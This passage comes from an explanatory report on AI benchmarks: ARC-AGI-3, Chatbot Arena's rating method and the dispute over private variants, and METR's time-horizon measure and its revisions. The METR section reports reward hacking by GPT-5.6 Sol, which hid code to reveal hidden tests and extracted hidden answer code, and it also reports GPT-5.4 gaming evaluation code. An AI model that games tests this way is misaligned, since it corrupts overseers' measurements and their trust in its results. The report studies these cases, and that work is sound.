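With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's 7.8%. The mixed comparison sets Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred settings against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, which makes Astra's score nearly thirteen times as high. With OpenAI's preferred settings, the closest match for Astra's 99.9% is Sol's 38.3%, although OpenAI obtained that score itself and on the public games. Astra did far better than Sol with either setup, so OpenAI had a strong result without mixing the two.

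Reporters could have avoided the mistake, because ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the Standard score that day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave both scores but described the adapter as closed to rival developers, whereas TNW pointed out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are partly right. Any paying customer can turn the features on, but they are part of OpenAI's service and don't help a competitor's model.

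The announcement also quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, who called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and said it had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure comes from testing with the adapter, where Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The Japanese version of the announcement changed Kamradt's "we" to "OpenAI", so a Japanese reader would think that OpenAI had set the human baseline and that Astra was only the best model OpenAI had tested.

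ARC Prize was more cautious in its own report, where it wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Its policy restricts where a developer can put the badge and requires it to be at least 30 pixels high, but has no rule about ARC Prize staff endorsing a product in the developer's launch announcement.

### Other developers' adapters

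By December 2026, Google's model also had a score with its own adapter. OpenAI had launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short article on a small technology site, reports the following scores from the foundation's results for the year.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
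|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If these figures are right, the Standard harness lowers the score of Google's model even more than that of OpenAI's, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapters. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to rank the best models, while the Standard scores still separate them, with Anthropic's model first. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will require models to come up with new ideas.

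## Chatbot Arena: a ranking by users' votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that relies on its visitors to judge models' answers. This lets it cover tasks such as writing a wedding speech, where a program can't check whether a model has done well as it can in ARC-AGI-3's games. Visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. According to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment by April 2025.

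### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a speech for a sister's wedding, and sees two answers side by side, marked "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both models before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. The site's operators decide how often each model appears.

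Arena rates AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports and online games, because a simple count of wins would favour a model that met mostly weak opponents. The method gives each AI model a single strength rating, choosing the ratings that best fit all the votes. The ratings of two models that never met can still be compared if the models have opponents in common.

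The operators put these strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B has a rating of R_B, the chance that A wins a vote, leaving out ties, is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. With a lead of 200 points, A should win 76%. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only when compared with another rating.

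The leads at the top of the ranking are much smaller than 100 points. The table shows some ratings for 16–22 November 2026 from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the leader's advantage.

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
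| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | 56% |

Voters can be expected to prefer the first-ranked model to the 22nd only 56% of the time, a difference that few users would notice in a day's work. The rankings are also less precise than they look. If a model ranked below only those rivals whose error margins lie entirely above its own, the top four would share first place and the next six would share third.

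Arena avoids several problems of the benchmarks described so far. It has no answer key that could be wrong or leak, and visitors ask new questions every day. The operators' founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), analysed over 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgements. But a vote records only which answer a visitor liked, and someone who asks how a medicine works may well prefer a clear, confident answer with a mistake in it.

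### Length and formatting

Voters also tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists, even when the content is no better. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by making the answers wordier. In August 2024 the operators introduced an adjustment called style control to separate the effects of length and formatting from the quality of the answers.

Style control adds terms to the formula that measure how much the two answers differ in length and in their number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software then estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style from the same votes. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, a lead of 100 points, but usually writes much longer answers. If the software estimates from all the site's votes that such a difference in length is worth 40 points, A's adjusted lead is 60 points, so A should win about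 59% of the votes when the two models' answers are the same length.

Style control adjusts only for features that the software counts, so a model can still gain votes by flattering the user. It may also overcorrect, because it can't fully separate useful length from padding. For example, an answer to a mathematics question may be longer because it includes the steps that the user needed.

### Llama 4

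In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, and advertised a high Arena rating for it. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. When the released model was later added to the ranking, it ranked far lower.

Meta had described the highly rated version as an experimental chat version, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference. The operators still said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they promised to tighten their rules. As with OpenAI's preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, customers couldn't get the model that was tested. But the o3 preview was an early version of a coming product, whereas Meta named both versions together and released only one.

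### The best of 27

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many more versions on Arena before the launch. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models Arena ranks. They first became suspicious when a Cohere model seemed to appear on Arena less often than its rivals.

To find unreleased models, the researchers wrote a program that visited Arena about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models who they were. In 5,864 battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, they traced 64 private models to ten organisations. Meta had 27 of these (all in March), Google had ten and Amazon had seven. In about 500 more battles on a separate ranking for models that read images, they found another 16 from Meta. These attributions rely on the models' own answers, which can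 be wrong. The researchers couldn't identify another 14 models.

A developer that tests 27 variants can release the one with the highest rating and keep the other ratings secret. This inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each measured rating includes a random error and the developer picks the variant whose error raised its rating the most.

The size of the effect follows from the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. (The table above fits this rule, since 4,262 votes give a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% margin of about 10.) If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of several independent errors is on average:

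- 0.85 standard errors with 3 variants;
- 1.54 with 10;
- 2.0 with 27;
- 2.25 with 50.

If Meta's 27 variants all had a true rating of 1,500 and received 3,000 votes each, the highest measured rating would therefore be about 1,513. Voters would hardly notice a 13-point difference, which raises the expected share of wins from 50% to 52%. But in the November 2026 ranking, 13 extra points would lift a model from seventh place to third.

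Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of selection always inflates the expected rating if the measured ratings vary at all, but their estimates of the inflation's size are less reliable. In one place they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in a simulation, and in another about 100 points from 10. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because the expected maximum rises with the number of variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rule above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible for equally good variants.

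Real variants also differ in quality, and a developer gains more when it has better ones to choose from. LMArena considers this acceptable because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable if the developer then releases that model, so it doesn't apply to the Llama 4 launch. The variant that voters like best also may not be the best for other work.

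Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model that reads images, without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the error margins overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, because with margins of about 20 points, two identical copies will differ by 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't address the complaint, since a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would gain four places from noise.

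Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the higher-scoring version probably did appeal more to voters.

LMArena's best argument is that the effect of lucky errors fades. After release, new visitors vote on the chosen model, and their votes don't have this bias. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then gets 9,000 new ones, only a quarter of the original bias is left, about 3 points in the example. But developers announce their ratings at launch, when the bias is largest.

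### Who gets the users' prompts

Developers also learn from Arena what its users ask. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its models. A developer therefore collects more prompts if it has more models on the site or if its models appear more often. In Cohere's experiment, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

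Singh and colleagues estimated the shares of the data that developers had received up to April 2025, using the number of battles in which each of 243 public models had appeared. OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers typically also publish training data or code, had received 8.9%.

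LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by LMArena's own statistics. But the researchers' figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree. LMArena's criticism applies only if readers take the 8.9%, which covers one of the two kinds, as the figure for all open models.

The operators also influence these shares by choosing which models appear. An OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. This also gives the leading developers more of the data that could help them stay ahead. Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs of models whose results were still most uncertain, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was doing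 so.

Old prompts are useful because visitors send some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. The prompts also cover different topics from those of most businesses. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions are about *Star Trek*.

To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU.

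| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain the study reports as 112%. By the rating formula, that equals about 200 points against this opponent. MMLU scores didn't improve, so the models had become better at answering this kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

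LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so it can't show a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That agreement among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that human voters would rate a model trained on Arena's prompts as highly as the AI judge, GPT-4o, did.

The researchers call their estimate conservative because large developers have more Arena data than the experiment used. But OpenAI and Google also have conversations from their own popular chatbots, so they may gain less from Arena's prompts than the Cohere model in the experiment, which had trained on none in the first of the three runs. The experiment shows that Arena data can be valuable to a developer, but not how many points any company on the leaderboard gained from it.

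### Access and new rules

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. They found no academic laboratory with a private model on the site. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

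This answers the charge that only favoured developers could take part. It is less convincing about openness, because LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. The existing policy evidently didn't make that clear, so a small laboratory might not have known to ask.

The study called on Arena to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, picking the highest score would inflate the result by about 5 points on average. LMArena's plans included neither measure. LMArena said it had always published results only for models that the public can use.

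Instead, it planned to label a new model's score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This would help with cases like Meta's. With 2,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 equally good variants would start about 16 points too high, and another 2,000 votes would halve the error. But a developer that tested exactly ten variants would gain about 12 points and get no label.

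LMArena also promised to mark models that no longer take part in battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. An inactive model's rating can become outdated as the mix of prompts changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. If a model that was good at Russian stopped appearing in 2023, its old rating would understate how well it would do against the same rivals now.

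The researchers simulated such a change with four models and two kinds of task, and retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. They gave the models very uneven abilities, so the simulation shows that the ranking can go wrong this way, but not how often it does. Among open models, 88–89% disappeared, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### From student project to company

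Chatbot Arena began with Berkeley students trying to prove that their chatbot was better than Stanford's, co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang told the investment firm Felicis. They first had ChatGPT judge the answers, but this method wasn't rigorous enough. Grants and donations funded the project before it became a company, including support from Google's data-science site Kaggle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*.

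In April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched, the founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. It has since raised money three times (PYMNTS, *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*, 2025; LMArena, 2026; UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). The revenue figures are the company's own, annualized from its current rate.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annual revenue at the current rate |
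|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No commercial product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Visitors still use the public site for free, and their votes provide the data for the analyses.

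Arena thus earns money from companies whose models it ranks. When it relaunched the site in 2025, LMArena promised it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". It has a strong commercial reason to keep that promise, because developers would have little use for its ratings if the public stopped trusting them. Doing a client a crude favour, such as changing votes, would put the whole business at risk.

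A more realistic worry is that revenue could influence smaller decisions. The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of evaluations, battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. A strict limit on private variants, which Singh and colleagues wanted for scientific reasons, could now reduce the company's revenue. The operators also decide how often each model appears and when to retire it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a client's business had influenced these choices. No published evidence shows that it has.

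Arena could remove much of the doubt about private testing by publishing, next to each new rating, how many variants the developer had tried. Readers could then use the rule above to estimate the inflation. The variant count would also be useful for the alignment ranking the company added in October 2026, which marks models down for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News reports that several models from OpenAI, one of the companies Arena works with, lead the preliminary results.

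## METR's time horizon: an outside measure that developers cite

An Arena rating is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group, rates models in a more familiar unit, the time a person needs for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

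METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. It gave this explanation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the results.

### From tasks to hours

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are very short, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has clear requirements, and a program can mark the result.

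METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its time horizon estimates, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. If METR has no successful attempt to use, it relies on an estimate.

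Next, METR chooses a harness by testing the model on a small, separate set of tasks. It may use its own harness or a developer's product, such as Claude Code or Codex. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models ran in the same METR harness, with slight changes for o1. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve predicts that the model will succeed with probability

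p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR's software finds the h and β that best fit the passes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and its log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.7 each time the task length doubles. Then β is 0.7/ln 2, or about 1.01, and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour. The table shows the whole curve.

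| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

These are averages over many tasks. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that included the model's horizon at the time, it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Its results varied from one attempt to the next only on the rest.

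### The revisions of January and March 2026

In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute, but this affected the results less than the task changes did.

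| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Progress looked faster because the old models' estimated horizons fell and the new ones' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says this is a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

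These differences in doubling time greatly change forecasts that extend the trend. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 44 hours at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, 83 hours at 131 days and 206 hours at 89 days.

The revision also raised the number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error margins for the best models, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

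On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its software had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In a review of the method later that month, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The same figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

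The review also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data. It found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. The flatter curve then raises the estimate for long tasks, where the suite has little data to correct it.

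Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published had a larger effect, cutting Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the goal is to optimise a result as far as possible. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of work, and it succeeded in every attempt at one problem where Opus 4.5 always failed. Contamination could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

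On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

### Counting the attempts that cheated

METR's results also depend on how it treats reward hacking. It uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious behaviour in the records of each run, and staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure.

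This rule roughly halved the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of 13 hours when the exploits count as successes and 5.7 hours under the standard rule. The article is AI-generated, so its figures are less certain than those METR publishes.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

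| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can have a large effect on the measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester leaves those tasks out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The curve will therefore cross 50% at a task length below one day in the first case and probably well above one day in the other two. With Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

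METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The standard rule makes sense for a customer who wants the work done as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the rule can underestimate ability, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. It can also overestimate ability, because cheating that the reviewers miss counts as a success. METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

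Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. A chart showing only this number would place the two models side by side, even though the plausible range for one of them extended to weeks of work.

### Money, access and approval

METR doesn't take money from AI laboratories because it wants to minimise pressure to adjust its reports, a staff member told Mother Jones (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). That makes it more financially independent than Epoch AI or Arena, which both earn money from companies whose models they rank. But METR still needs the laboratories' cooperation to test a model before release or to see how it reasons.

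For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR had disclosed the same condition in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

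METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or soften its tone. But that understanding was informal. METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Developers are less able to block the time horizon than the rest of such a report. METR can publish anything that depends only on public information, and its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. But METR doesn't promise to cover every model. Its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so the chart is not a complete record of the best models.

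METR's closest contact with a developer so far was at Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

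One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require a researcher in that position to withdraw from the work. METR said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, though it had acknowledged in May that some have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

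METR's staff decide which harness gets the best work from a model and which attempts count as cheating, and the Sol result shows how much one such decision can change a score. None of this shows that METR has favoured anyone.

### What the hours mean and how people use them

The hours in METR's time horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours, though the name can be misread that way, and METR tries to correct the misunderstanding on its website. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR also doesn't treat a long list of small jobs as a long task, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

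METR's human testers know nothing about a project beyond the instructions, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

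Developers and forecasters often use the trend to predict what models will do next. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites a doubling time of roughly four months, close to METR's 131 days, and says that, if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would grow to 80 hours, or two working weeks, about nine months later.

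The prediction follows from the trend, but it goes well beyond what METR's suite could measure at the time. It is also for the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and if the same ratio held for the future model, its 80% horizon would be only about 8 hours.

Others rely on the chart even more heavily. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives rapidly, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

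The blogger Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what models can do at work. His main evidence comes from inside OpenAI. He says the length of real tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working alone on the company's real research tasks.

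| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve through each month's two figures, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The October horizon is far below the 11.3 hours METR gave Sol in June, but the rise since March implies a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. The fit is very rough because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the results suggest that Naam may be right about reliable work, even if METR's chart gives roughly the right pace at 50%.

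### Criticisms of the tasks, the 50% bar and the human times

The most common objection to METR's measure is that its tasks are nearly all about software, the field in which AI has advanced fastest. METR tested this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and warned that much of the data was less robust than its own. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It therefore defends the trend but concedes that a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to horizons in other jobs.

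Critics also object to the 50% threshold, because few employers would hand over work that comes back wrong half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons and reports that they have grown at a very similar rate. It doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. In the worked example above, the model with a 4-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this holds for real work.

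The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. METR's March review estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as large as 60% or none at all.

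Another flaw has the opposite effect. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, so if the people who would have needed longest give up, the average is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done this and asked METR for the data.

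Even perfectly accurate human times might not measure how difficult tasks are for an AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

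This finding affects the trend as well as individual scores. The best models went from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a range that covers most of that flat stretch, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may have come from the scale. METR agrees that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

### Longer tasks and tasks without a clear answer

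*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

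In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work.

Such tasks partly address the complaint about tidy software problems, but they lack the automatic marking that made the original tasks easy to score. When METR's own staff decide whether a model's work is useful, readers have to trust their judgment as well as their calculations.

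## Outside safety tests before release, as reported in system cards

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol depended on an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review it. Other evaluators test unreleased models on similar terms, usually to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm or would go beyond its instructions. The developer normally summarises their results in its system card, so readers often first learn of an outside finding from the developer's summary.

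### From the agreement to publication

Before a test, the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information to include everything an unreleased model writes, anything the tester produces by using that model, and the terms of the contract itself. Another extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model. A researcher with that contract could repeat a test after launch without asking permission, but the model would then have its safeguards on.

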